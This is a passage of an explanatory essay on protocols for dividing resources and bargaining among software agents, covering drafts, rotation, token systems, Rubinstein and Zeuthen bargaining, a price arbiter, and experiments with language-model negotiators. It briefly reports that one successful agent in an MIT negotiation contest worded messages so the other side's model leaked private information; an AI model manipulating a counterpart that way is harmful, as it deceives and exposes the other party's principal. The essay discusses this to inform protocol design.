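People often find the convention themselves. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, had pairs of people play the game repeatedly. Some pairs had to choose simultaneously, while others moved towards their choices in real time and could watch each other before committing. Real-time play led to more efficient and fairer outcomes, and Papadopoulos and colleagues note that some pairs came close to perfect alternation. Hawkins and Goldstone also varied the gap between the two payoffs. In real-time play, behaviour was more stable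 when the gap was large, even though a large gap also makes the better option more tempting. These results suggest that a booking protocol should let agents post visible, provisional choices before committing.

### Picking from a list

When the agents know in advance all the items they will divide, they can hold a draft, picking one item at a time in a fixed order. In a round-robin draft, the order is the same in every round, such as A, B, C, then A, B, C again.

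Round-robin guarantees EF1, meaning that any envy disappears once some single item is removed from the envied bundle. If A picks first and C picks last, C may envy A, but not once A's first pick is removed. A's second item was still available when C made its first pick, so C likes its own item at least as much. The same is true of C's second pick and A's third, and of each later pair, so C likes its bundle at least as much as what remains of A's. A doesn't envy C, because A picks before C in every round.

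This argument works as long as everyone finishes one round of picks before anyone starts the next, so the order within a round can change. It also depends on agents valuing each item separately. If two adjoining slots are worth much more together than apart, the guarantee can fail.

EF1 still leaves the designer a lot of choice. In *Who Picks First?*, Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) give the example of three fans who share tickets to seven games and all rank the games the same way, from 1 (best) to 7. The points in brackets count 7 for the best game, 6 for the next, and so on.

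| Draft | Picking order | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round-robin** | ABC, ABC, A | 1, 4, 7 (12) | 2, 5 (9) | 3, 6 (7) |
| **Snake** | ABC, CBA, A | 1, 6, 7 (10) | 2, 5 (9) | 3, 4 (9) |
| **Block-snake** | ABC, BAC, C | 1, 5 (10) | 2, 4 (10) | 3, 6, 7 (8) |

Round-robin gives Alice the first pick in every round and the spare ticket. A snake draft reverses the order each round, which helps Carol, but Alice still gets the first pick and the spare ticket. In the block-snake draft, which Chernulich and Yenmez recommend, a lottery decides who gets the spare items. The lottery's losers pick before its winners in every round, and the order within each group reverses each round.

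Chernulich and Yenmez prove that the block-snake is the only draft that satisfies EF1 and two further principles. First, an agent with fewer items should not envy a larger bundle once any one item is removed from it, even the least valuable. Second, early picks should not add up to a lasting advantage among agents with the same number of items. If everyone ranks the items alike, whoever is ahead on one pick must be behind on the next.

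This doesn't clearly make the block-snake the fairest draft. In the table, the snake's scores of 10, 9 and 9 are closer together than the block-snake's 10, 10 and 8. When two fans share 19 games, the block-snake gives 99 points to the fan with nine tickets and 91 to the fan with ten, while a snake that starts with the nine-ticket fan gives both 95. Chernulich and Yenmez accept these wider gaps because nobody is entitled to the spare item, and because they want a guarantee that holds whatever that item is worth. A designer who knows roughly what the items are worth may do better with a snake that starts with whoever gets fewer items.

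### Why drafts reward strategic picking

Suppose the furniture maker's agent ranks four slots a, b, c, d from best to worst, and the sign maker's agent ranks them b, c, d, a. They hold a snake draft in which the furniture maker picks first and last. If both pick honestly, the furniture maker takes a, the sign maker takes b and c, and the furniture maker is left with d. But if the furniture maker starts with b, the sign maker takes c and d, and the furniture maker can still take a. It then has its two favourite slots instead of its best and its worst.

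Chernulich and Yenmez prove that no choice of order avoids this. If at least two agents receive more than one item, no draft can both guarantee EF1 and be strategy-proof. Drafts that guarantee EF1 fail even a weaker test, which requires that no lie gives an agent a bundle that is better item by item. For two agents with at least two items each, the same conflict affects every rule that allocates all the items and ignores their names. It is still unknown whether the conflict affects every such rule for three or more agents who each get at least two items.

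A draft is strategy-proof if each agent takes its whole share in a single turn, but the first agent then takes all the best items, so the draft no longer guarantees EF1. The workshop may do better to hold a separate draft for each week, with one pick per company and the order reversed the next week. No company then has a later pick in the same pool to plan for, but the workshop can only judge fairness week by week.

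How much this matters depends on what agents know about each other. Chernulich and Yenmez show that no other strategy gives an agent a better worst case or a better best case than picking honestly, so an agent with no idea of the others' rankings has little reason to lie. But they also cite Budish and Cantillon's research on a course draft at Harvard Business School, where students manipulated their rankings substantially and were materially worse off as a result. Software agents that keep records of past drafts could probably predict each other's picks at least as well as those students did.

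Drafts also ignore how strongly an agent prefers one item to another. In another of Chernulich and Yenmez's examples, two agents rank four items the same way. One values them at 4, 3, 2 and 0.5, and the other at 100, 3, 2 and 1. If the first agent picks first and last, it gets 4.5 and the other gets 5. Both would gain by swapping bundles, which would give them 5 and 101.

### Tasks that arrive over time

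A draft needs a complete list of tasks, but repair jobs and support tickets arrive one at a time. The usual solution is rotation, in which each new task goes to whoever has waited longest. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) studies rotation in American foster care, where supervisors should aim for equitable caseloads under federal guidelines. Some supervisors have tried matching cases to skills instead. In a survey quoted in the paper, respondents described experienced caseworkers who became overwhelmed because they kept getting the difficult cases.

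Rotation equalises the number of tasks but ignores which tasks suit which workers. Suppose infants' cases and teenagers' cases arrive equally often. Caseworker A values an infant's case at 4 and a teenager's at 1, and caseworker B values them at 3 and 2. (Highsmith's model assumes that every task has positive value to the worker.) Under rotation, both get cases worth 2.5 each on average. If A gave B two teenagers' cases in exchange for one infant's case, A would gain 2 and B would gain 1. Such trades are possible whenever two workers differ in how they value one type of task relative to another. Highsmith proves that the probability that rotation allocates tasks efficiently falls to zero as the number of tasks grows.

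Highsmith's alternative, the Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism, uses artificial money and works as follows:

1. Each worker reports how much it values each type of task.
2. A computer simulates a market in which workers spend artificial money on probability shares of future tasks.
3. The computer reduces the budget of any worker who would end up with too many tasks and increases the budget of any worker who would end up with too few, until expected numbers are equal and supply matches demand. Highsmith proves that such a solution always exists.
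4. When a task arrives, a lottery with the resulting probabilities decides who gets it.

In the example, A would get every infant's case and B every teenager's case. Their caseloads would still be equal in the long run, and no trade could make both better off. But A's average value per case would rise from 2.5 to 4, while B's would fall from 2.5 to 2. B would need more than half the cases to make up for this, which the balance requirement rules out. Highsmith acknowledges that not every worker would do better under the mechanism than under rotation. The problem should be smaller in a large group with varied tastes, because Highsmith shows that nearly everyone in such a group can get tasks close to their favourites.

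Caseloads can also diverge in the short run, because no mechanism can guarantee both an efficient result and caseloads within one task of equal. The median American caseworker handles about 14 cases a quarter, and Highsmith calculates that the expected deviation from an equal share would be at most about 4 cases.

An efficient mechanism with equal long-run caseloads also cannot be strategy-proof. If B claimed to value an infant's case at 10, its preference for infants would look stronger than A's, and B would get all the infants' cases, which are worth 3 each to B, instead of cases worth 2. Highsmith proves that such gains become negligible in large groups with diverse tasks if the mechanism balances the number of tasks. If it balances total workload instead, simulations suggest the gains can remain large. Rotation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on workers' reported preferences.

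An employer would also want to know whether people do better work on the tasks they prefer. Highsmith offers a way to estimate this from past records and a one-question survey. In simulations with about twenty workers, the method's predictions of whether productivity would rise or fall were correct about 90% of the time. The mechanism itself is still untested in a real agency.

### Tokens that reward yielding

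Drafts and rotation don't account for urgency, unless the designer adds a market like Highsmith's. A token system, often called a karma system, lets an agent earn priority for later by yielding now. Every agent starts with the same number of tokens, which it can't exchange for money. When two agents want the same slot, each offers some tokens. The higher bidder gets the slot and gives the tokens it offered to the agent that yielded, which can then bid more the next time it has an urgent order.

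Suppose the Thursday slot is worth 5 to a company with an urgent order and 1 to a company with a routine one, and each company has an urgent order in half of all weeks. Under strict alternation, the slot goes to an urgent order half the time and is worth 3 a week on average. With tokens, the slot could go to an urgent order whenever either company has one, which is three weeks out of four. The average would rise to 4, and over many weeks each company would still get about half the slots.

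An agent that bids high every week will run out of tokens and lose the slot when it needs it most, so it has a reason to reveal which weeks are really urgent. The agents also don't need a common scale of urgency, because each one only has to compare its own weeks. A rich company gets no more tokens than a poor one. But a company whose orders are always urgent also gets no more tokens, and so no more slots, than one whose orders rarely are. That is fair if both have an equal claim to the machine, but a hospital, for example, should probably have a stronger claim than a toy shop.

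The main weakness of tokens is that they are only worth having if there are enough future turns to spend them on. If the companies' contracts end in December, a token is worth little in the last week of the year, and neither company has much reason to yield. Newcomers are another difficulty, because they need a starting balance and a company could create extra agents just to collect it.

### Whether learning agents take turns unaided

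Instead of writing a rule, a designer might hope that agents will learn to take turns through experience. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this in the Honey-Jar Game, in which between two and ten agents start two steps away from a prize. In each round, every agent either takes a step or stays put, and everyone's position is visible. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed share. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The agents then return to the start for another episode.

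The agents used Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation, and updates the table as it plays. They could not communicate, though in some versions they could see who had won the previous episode. Training lasted 1,000 episodes with two agents and about 385,000 with ten.

To judge the results, Papadopoulos and colleagues define perfect alternation: in any n consecutive episodes, each of the n agents wins exactly once. Their main measure of how close agents come to this, called CALT, looks at every run of n episodes and multiplies two numbers:

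- the number of different agents that reached the prize, divided by the total number of arrivals, all squared;
- the average, over the n episodes, of (n − arrivals in that episode) / (n − 1), which falls when agents tie.

With three agents, the sequence A, B, C scores 1. If B wins, then C, and then A and B tie, there are four arrivals by three different agents. The first number is 0.5625 and the second is 0.833, so the score, their product, is 0.469. If A wins three times in a row, the score is only 0.11, even though no prize is wasted.

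Q-learning agents that could see who had won the previous episode scored worse on this measure than agents that moved at random.

| Number of agents | CALT, random play | CALT, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 |

Yet outcomes often looked fair by a conventional measure, reward fairness, which divides the lowest total reward by the highest. It was 0.962 with five agents and above 0.9 in many other versions, though only 0.640 in one version with three agents. Totals can be nearly equal if one agent wins for a long stretch and then another does, or if agents often tie and share the reward.

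Reward fairness, as calculated here, also leaves out any agent that earned nothing, which makes it easy to criticise. In a companion paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues used a version that counts every agent, but it still exceeded 0.92 with three or more agents. With two agents, one monopolised the prize, and this version detected that. The companion paper also offers another way to monitor alternation, by checking how regular each agent's waits are and how equal the numbers of wins are. This ranked outcomes much as the detailed measures did and took between a sixth and a twentieth of the time.

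Alternation improved early in training, while the agents were still trying many random moves, then fell below the level of random play as they settled into habits. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons. An agent that yields may not benefit until its turn comes again, and a simple learner doesn't connect the two events. Each agent is also adapting to others that keep changing, with no signal to show whose turn it is. A version with neural networks did no better with three agents, scoring 0.126 against 0.134 for the basic method. Both methods use simple learners, and more sophisticated ones might do better. A small change in motivation can also help. In earlier two-agent experiments that Papadopoulos and colleagues review, Q-learning agents with an aversion to losses learned to alternate when they could watch each other move.

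### Language models and limited resources

In an early test, GPT-4 could not match even a simple pattern of alternation, although language models are trained on a great deal of text about taking turns. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes the test, in which Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated games. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

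Later models had mixed results in the same game. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games in February 2025 in which copies of the same model played each other and could not exchange messages. When their choices matched, one player got 10 and the other 7; otherwise both got nothing. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B was still mostly uncoordinated. Coordination fell sharply when the prompt described an agent as selfish.

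However, Buscemi and colleagues measured whether the players' choices matched, not whether the players took turns. A pair that always chose one player's favourite would score as well as a pair that alternated, although the first pair would get 10 and 7 a round and the second would average 8.5 each. The results show that some models can learn to coordinate without talking, but not that they share the benefits.

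Mori and Johnson tested a harder problem, in which three or four agents had to keep their requests within a capacity of one or two units. In each round, each agent chose whether to request a unit. It knew the capacity and recent demand but could not communicate with the others. With four agents and two units, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that flipped coins would have exceeded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson think the models tend to make the same choice at the same time because they reason similarly from the same history.

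The instructions had a large effect. In groups of three with one unit to share, agents described as optimists exceeded capacity in 89% of rounds. Agents described as cautious did so in 25%, about the same as a random strategy tuned to the capacity. Caution also led to long waits. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents fell into a group that rarely made requests, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents got nothing in 100 rounds.

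These numbers support only limited conclusions. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the agents' assigned personalities. The scoring also gave agents little reason to hold back. An agent that stayed away when the others had exactly filled the resource lost a point. Joining would have caused an overload and lost it the same point, while lowering the others' scores. Still, the agents could have gained from a schedule. With four agents and two units, two pairs taking turns would have averaged 0 points per agent, against −0.375 for coin-flipping. The agents couldn't communicate, so they would have had to infer a schedule from past demand.

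### A rule of courtesy

A protocol can supply the missing signal directly. Danassis and Faltings (2019), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, designed a convention for agents that share identical resources and cannot talk to each other. Suppose 16 companies share four identical machines. The protocol uses a public signal that everyone can see, such as a day that cycles from Monday to Thursday. For each day, an agent has a plan either to use a particular machine or to stay away. The plans are random at first, and the agents revise them as follows:

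- If two or more agents try to use the same machine, each of them gives it up for that day of the week with a fixed probability. When many agents compete for few machines, a probability of about 59% gives the best guarantee of speed.
- An agent that planned to stay away watches one machine at random. If the machine is free, the agent plans to use it on that day in future.

Eventually, every machine is in use every day and nobody collides.

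Courtesy alone would be easy to exploit, because an agent that never backed off would drive all the others away. Danassis and Faltings therefore add a monitor that records who has used each machine. Each company may use a machine on only one day in four, and a company that exceeds this quota loses access or faces another penalty. The monitor needs no information about anyone's plans or preferences. Danassis and Faltings prove that, under this quota, a sufficiently patient agent can gain almost nothing by abandoning the convention, because its turn will come anyway.

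The monitor can enforce the quota with a log or with artificial cash. In the cash version, each agent starts with just enough to pay for one use. After a successful use, it gets back slightly less than it paid, so it can't afford another until the next cycle, when the price drops by the same amount. Unlike karma tokens, this cash only enforces equal turns, and an agent can't save it for an urgent week.

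In simulations, agents using the convention settled on a schedule more than 100 times faster than agents using standard learning algorithms. The convention also gave every agent an equal share, while one of those algorithms, EXP3, left 12 of 16 agents with essentially nothing. Another, EXP4, was almost as fair as the convention when four machines were available, but only after Danassis and Faltings had given it a list of fair schedules to choose from. Agents using the convention still collide while they work out the schedule. With 64 agents and eight machines, the losses from these early collisions outweighed the discounted benefits of later use, although the learning algorithms did far worse.

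The convention treats all machines and days as equally good. Danassis and Faltings leave open the case of unequal resources. If every company prefers Thursday, giving each the same number of turns is no longer enough to be fair. The workshop would also have to rotate the days, for example by moving each company's slot forward one day every month.

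## Bargaining by offers and concessions

Taking turns works best when the turns are worth about the same. When they aren't, two companies may do better by bargaining. Suppose the sign maker has booked Thursday, but the furniture maker has a more urgent order. If the furniture maker takes over the slot, the companies together gain $1,000 and must agree on a payment that divides this gain. A bargaining protocol sets rules for who may propose a division, what happens after a refusal and when the talks end.

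### Alternating offers

The best-known bargaining protocol works as follows:

1. The furniture maker's agent proposes a division of the gain.
2. The sign maker's agent either accepts, which ends the negotiation, or refuses.
3. After a refusal, a day goes by and the sign maker's agent makes its own proposal, which the furniture maker's agent can accept or refuse.
4. The agents keep swapping roles until one of them accepts.

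Delay shrinks the gain because it leaves less time to prepare the job. The discount factor, d, is the fraction of the gain that remains after one more round. If d is 0.9, a gain of $1,000 now falls to $900 after one round and $810 after two.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two self-interested agents should do. Let x be the share that the proposer can secure. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer a day later and gets x of a smaller gain, which is worth d × x today. The current proposer therefore has to offer d × x, has no reason to offer more, and keeps the rest:

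x = 1 − (d × x), so x = 1 / (1 + d).

With d at 0.9, the furniture maker keeps about $526 and the sign maker gets $474. Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible result if neither agent believes threats that the other would have no reason to carry out. The sign maker's agent could announce that it will refuse anything below $600, but once it is offered $474, refusing gains it nothing. The theory therefore predicts no haggling, since the first offer is already the best the other side can hope for.

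The first mover's advantage shrinks as the rounds get faster. If each round of delay reduces the gain by only 1%, the first mover gets $503 and the other agent $497. As delay becomes negligible, the agents reach essentially the Nash bargaining solution, as Albayaydh and Zhao note, even though no one instructs them to maximise a product.

Patience matters more than moving first. Suppose the furniture maker loses 10% of its benefit with each day of delay and the sign maker loses 20%. The furniture maker then gets $714 if it proposes first and $643 if it proposes second. Both companies face the same rules, but the one that loses less by waiting gets most of the gain. This is harmless between two businesses of similar size, but less so when one side is a tenant who has to move out on Friday.

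A limit on the number of rounds can distort the result far more. If the talks end for good after the last refusal, the agent that proposes last can demand nearly everything, and both agents can foresee this from the start. With d at 0.9, the first proposer can expect the following.

| Rounds allowed | First proposer's share of $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $100 |
| 3 | $910 |
| 10 | $343 |
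| 11 | $691 |
| No limit | $526 |

Developers often cap the number of messages to save computing costs, and may not realise that an odd cap favours one side and an even cap the other. A workshop that wants the talks to end could instead close them at random, with a 10% chance after each refusal, so that neither side can count on making the last offer. For agents that care only about their average gain, this has the same effect as losing 10% of the value each round.

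All this assumes that each agent knows how patient the other is. When they don't know, an agent may refuse a reasonable offer to show that it can wait, and the delay wastes part of the gain from agreement.

### Monotonic concession and Zeuthen's rule

In alternating offers, an agent may ask for more on Wednesday than it did on Tuesday. The monotonic concession protocol, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin analyse in *Rules of Encounter*, forbids this:

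1. Both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. If one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other asked for, they have a deal.
3. Otherwise, each agent either stands firm or concedes, by making a proposal that is better for the other side. It can't take a concession back.
4. If both stand firm in the same round, the talks end and each gets its disagreement payoff.

The protocol leaves open who should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested an answer in 1930. An agent that stands firm risks a breakdown in order to get its own proposal instead of the other's. Zeuthen asked how large a risk the agent would tolerate:

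risk limit = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal.

If an agent would gain 90 from its own proposal and 40 from the other's, its limit is (90 − 40)/90, or 56%. At any lower chance of breakdown, holding out for 90 is worth more on average than accepting 40. Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent with the lower limit concedes, because what it would lose by conceding is a smaller fraction of what it would lose in a breakdown. It concedes just enough to give the other agent the lower limit.

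In the earlier example, agents A and B had 100 machine hours to divide. A gains 1 from each hour and B gains 4, but B can use at most 60 hours. Suppose A first offers B 10 hours and B asks for 60. A's limit is the 56% just calculated. B would gain 240 from its own proposal and 40 from A's, so its limit is 83%. A's limit is lower, so it concedes and offers 41 hours. B then has the lower limit and reduces its demand to 58. A offers 43, B asks for 56, and they continue in small steps until they agree on 50 hours for B.

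Fifty hours is also the Nash solution for this problem, and this is no coincidence. A's limit is 1 minus the ratio of its gain under B's proposal to its gain under its own, and B's limit has the same form. Comparing the two and rearranging shows that A has the lower limit exactly when

A's gain × B's gain under A's proposal < A's gain × B's gain under B's proposal.

Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, and it must concede until its proposal has the larger product. The product therefore rises with every step until it can rise no further. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1956 that this process leads to the Nash solution. A designer can therefore have a central server compute that solution or let the agents reach it themselves by following Zeuthen's rule.

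The second way has two weaknesses. An agent can't calculate the other's limit without knowing the other's payoffs, so it must rely on reports that may be false. The rule also doesn't determine which agent should concede when their limits are equal, which can happen near the end. For example, the limits are equal if A offers 49 hours and B asks for 51. Each would like the other to concede, and if neither does, they lose everything because of a two-hour difference.

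An agent that knows nothing about the other's payoffs can follow a timetable of concessions instead. Albayaydh and Zhao based their bargaining protocol on a 1998 proposal of this kind by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings. In its simplest form, a buyer's offer at time t, with a deadline at time T, is

offer = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t/T)^(1/β).

The number β sets how quickly an agent concedes. Suppose a buyer opens at $800 and will pay at most $1,000. Halfway to the deadline, it offers $900 if β is 1, $806 if β is 0.2 and $974 if β is 5. This timetable is part of the agent's strategy, so the agent should keep it private. A seller that recognises the pattern of a high β can wait for the price to rise.

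### An arbiter that splits the difference

The agents could also skip the haggling. Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer of the technology company Cognizant, built a demonstration in which ordinary code sets the price. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes how it works when a consumer's agents look for a holiday:

1. The buyer's side files a mandate that it can't change later. The mandate states what the consumer wants and the most they will pay, which the seller never sees.
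2. The agents can discuss options and prices, but nothing they write is binding.
3. Each seller's software submits a sealed bid with its lowest acceptable price. The seller's language model has no say in the number.
4. The arbiter takes the buyer's ceiling or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. If the seller's floor is higher than this, there is no agreement. Otherwise, the price is halfway between the two.
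5. The consumer decides whether to approve the offer, and only then does the system hold the money and complete the booking.

For a trip with a catalogue price of $1,050, a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955. This is the Nash solution when both sides care only about money, because splitting the $90 gap evenly maximises the product of their gains. If the ceiling were $900, it would be below the floor and there would be no deal.

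Hodjat uses code for the arbiter because language models can be unpredictable and hard to trust with prices and payments. They are also often too agreeable, and might accept a price that their principals would reject. The arbiter always produces the same price from the same limits, and an auditor can check it.

The arbiter can't tell whether the reported limits are true. If the seller reports a floor of $970 instead of $910, the price becomes $985, and the seller's gain rises from $45 to $75. Similarly, the buyer could report a ceiling of $930 to an honest seller and pay $920. If both lie, the reported floor is above the reported ceiling, and they lose a trade worth $90. Cognizant acknowledges that the system has no safeguard against misreporting. Keeping the language models away from the numbers doesn't prevent it, because the company that runs the seller's software chooses the floor.

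The price can also reveal the other side's limit. A buyer that reported a ceiling of $1,000 and paid $955 can work out that the seller's floor was $910, and report a ceiling barely above that next time. Cognizant also notes that the formula considers only price, so it ignores timing, quality and cancellation terms, and that any change to the request needs a new deal. It adds that if many markets came to depend on one arbiter, the arbiter's failure could stop them all.

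### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

Changing the arbiter's formula cannot fully solve the problem of agents misreporting their limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that when neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile, a protocol can get honest reports only by forcing agents to take part, bringing in outside money or giving up some worthwhile trades.

In the example, the seller exaggerates its floor because its report affects the price. To remove that incentive, the arbiter would have to pay the seller an amount that does not depend on the seller's own report. For every worthwhile trade to go ahead, that amount has to be the buyer's ceiling, $1,000, and by the same reasoning the buyer has to pay the seller's floor, $910. Both sides could then safely tell the truth, but the arbiter would lose $90 on the deal. It could charge everyone a fee for taking part, but then a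 seller with a high floor and little hope of a sale would stay away. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no set of payments avoids both problems while keeping both sides truthful and letting every worthwhile trade go ahead.

The loss need not be large. Suppose the floor and the ceiling are each equally likely to be anywhere between $900 and $1,000, and the price is halfway between the reports. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) found an equilibrium in which both sides shade their reports by predictable amounts. A seller with a floor of $910 reports about $932, and a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 reports $975. The price is then about $953, so the two lies almost cancel out. But if the floor is $940 and the ceiling $960, the reports are about $952 and $948, and the trade fails. The parties trade only if the ceiling is at least $25 above the floor, and they realise about 84% of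 the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no protocol does better under these assumptions without a subsidy.

A simple alternative is for the workshop to announce a fixed price of $950 in advance, which each side can only accept or refuse. Neither side then has any reason to lie. Trades fail when both limits are above $950 or both are below it, and the parties realise 75% of the possible gains. The designer gives up nine percentage points, but an agent's skill at guessing and bluffing no longer matters. The price must come from a source other than the two parties, such as an appraisal or records of past sales.

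### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

These results describe agents that calculate perfectly. *Agentic markets* points out that language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies. How well they bargain also depends heavily on their prompts and surroundings.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real goods. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then spent a week posting listings and haggling in ordinary language on the office messaging system. A program called on the agents in random order, but there was no other negotiation protocol, and nobody could step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

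Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know about this difference.

The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku both when selling and when buying. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once by an Opus agent and once by a Haiku agent, and the Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. In a broader comparison that also accounted for the buyer's model, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 between two Opus agents, though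 these averages cover different items. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. A lab-grown ruby also sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. The Opus agent started at $60 for the ruby and let several buyers bid the price up, while the Haiku agent started at $40 and came down.

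The employees barely noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages aren't conclusive, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4. But the employees also showed no clear preference for Opus. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. A gap of a few dollars on used goods is probably hard to notice without a comparison.

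Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for asking price. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less.

### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the exercise with more control. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their taste in reading. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor, with the aim of sending everyone home with a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well the agent understood their taste. The agents ordered 61% of pairs of books the same way their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

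The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the first experiment, the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

*Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone leave with a book. The cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a book that they ranked lower, but being ruthless improved an agent's score by only 0.02. Running on Opus instead of Haiku improved it by 0.12. The scale runs from 0 to 1, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, from the Swedish business site Realtid.

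The agent's score was based on Claude's ranking of the books, not the person's own. The two rankings agreed on only 61% of pairs, so a better score may not have meant a much better book for the person. An agent could well help the person more by asking them a few more questions than by bargaining better.

### Warm and cold agents

In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created, the impression they left on the other side,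 and how quickly they reached a deal. The competition eventually covered more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

In an analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to win. In negotiations with several issues, warm agents also earned more points for themselves and created more value in total. In completed deals, however, warm agents took a smaller share and dominant agents a larger one. Warmth helped mostly by preventing breakdowns, which leave both sides with nothing.

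The winning agent combined a conventional method of preparing for negotiations with techniques specific to AI. Prompts that told an agent to reason step by step before replying were also effective, as was manipulation. Clubic reports that one of the most successful agents worded its messages so that the other side's model gave away private information. This matters to protocol designers because a contest that rewards results will also reward manipulation unless the rules prevent it.

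These findings only seem to contradict Anthropic's. Every agent in the competition ran on the same model, so only the prompts could separate winners from losers. Participants had days to refine theirs, while Anthropic's employees gave a few instructions in a short interview. The competition also shows only a correlation, because the researchers scored how much each prompt emphasised warmth rather than assigning warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. What works on GPT-4o-mini also may not work on the much stronger models that companies use now.

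### Checking messages against the rules

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether a stricter protocol would improve the bargaining, which neither of these experiments did. They used two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two copies of the same model divided 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. The total value is highest, at 400, when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. Splitting both goods in half looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

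The agents negotiated under three conditions. In the first, they simply talked. In the second, they had to use set message types for offers, acceptances and withdrawals, in a fixed order. The third added a verification layer, a program between the agents that sent back any message that broke the rules and flagged suspicious ones, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous offer.

| Condition | Agreement, Llama 3.1 | Efficiency, Llama 3.1 | Agreement, Llama 4 Scout | Efficiency, Llama 4 Scout |
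|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | about 97% | 75% | 93% | 76% |
| Set message types | 100% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| Set message types with verification | 100% | 78% | 100% | 83% |

Efficiency is averaged over the negotiations that the researchers' software recorded as successful. Verification hardly changed this average. The smaller model gained 2.4 percentage points, about a tenth of its gap to the best outcome, and the larger one lost 0.7. Verification made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 15 points to 8. With 30 negotiations per condition, small differences between averages could be due to chance.

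The set message types helped more, partly because they made agreement unmistakable. When the agents talked freely, one pair clearly agreed on 60 units and 40, but the software did not register the deal because neither agent had used the word "accept". Another agent added "accept" to its own counter-offer. In a real market, either case could lead to a dispute over whether a contract exists.

Even with verification, the smaller model did little better than splitting everything in half. A program that checks whether an offer is valid can't alert the agents to a better trade. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models may settle for even splits because these sound fair, or concede early because their training makes them agreeable, but the experiment didn't test either explanation. If the agents were willing to report how much they value each good, an arbiter could compute the best division directly,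 but it would face the same problem of false reports.

### Equal rules for unequal agents

Every agent in Anthropic's office market faced the same rules, so the market met the symmetry condition. People with weaker agents still lost money to people with stronger ones. Whether that is unfair depends on where the stronger agent's advantage comes from.

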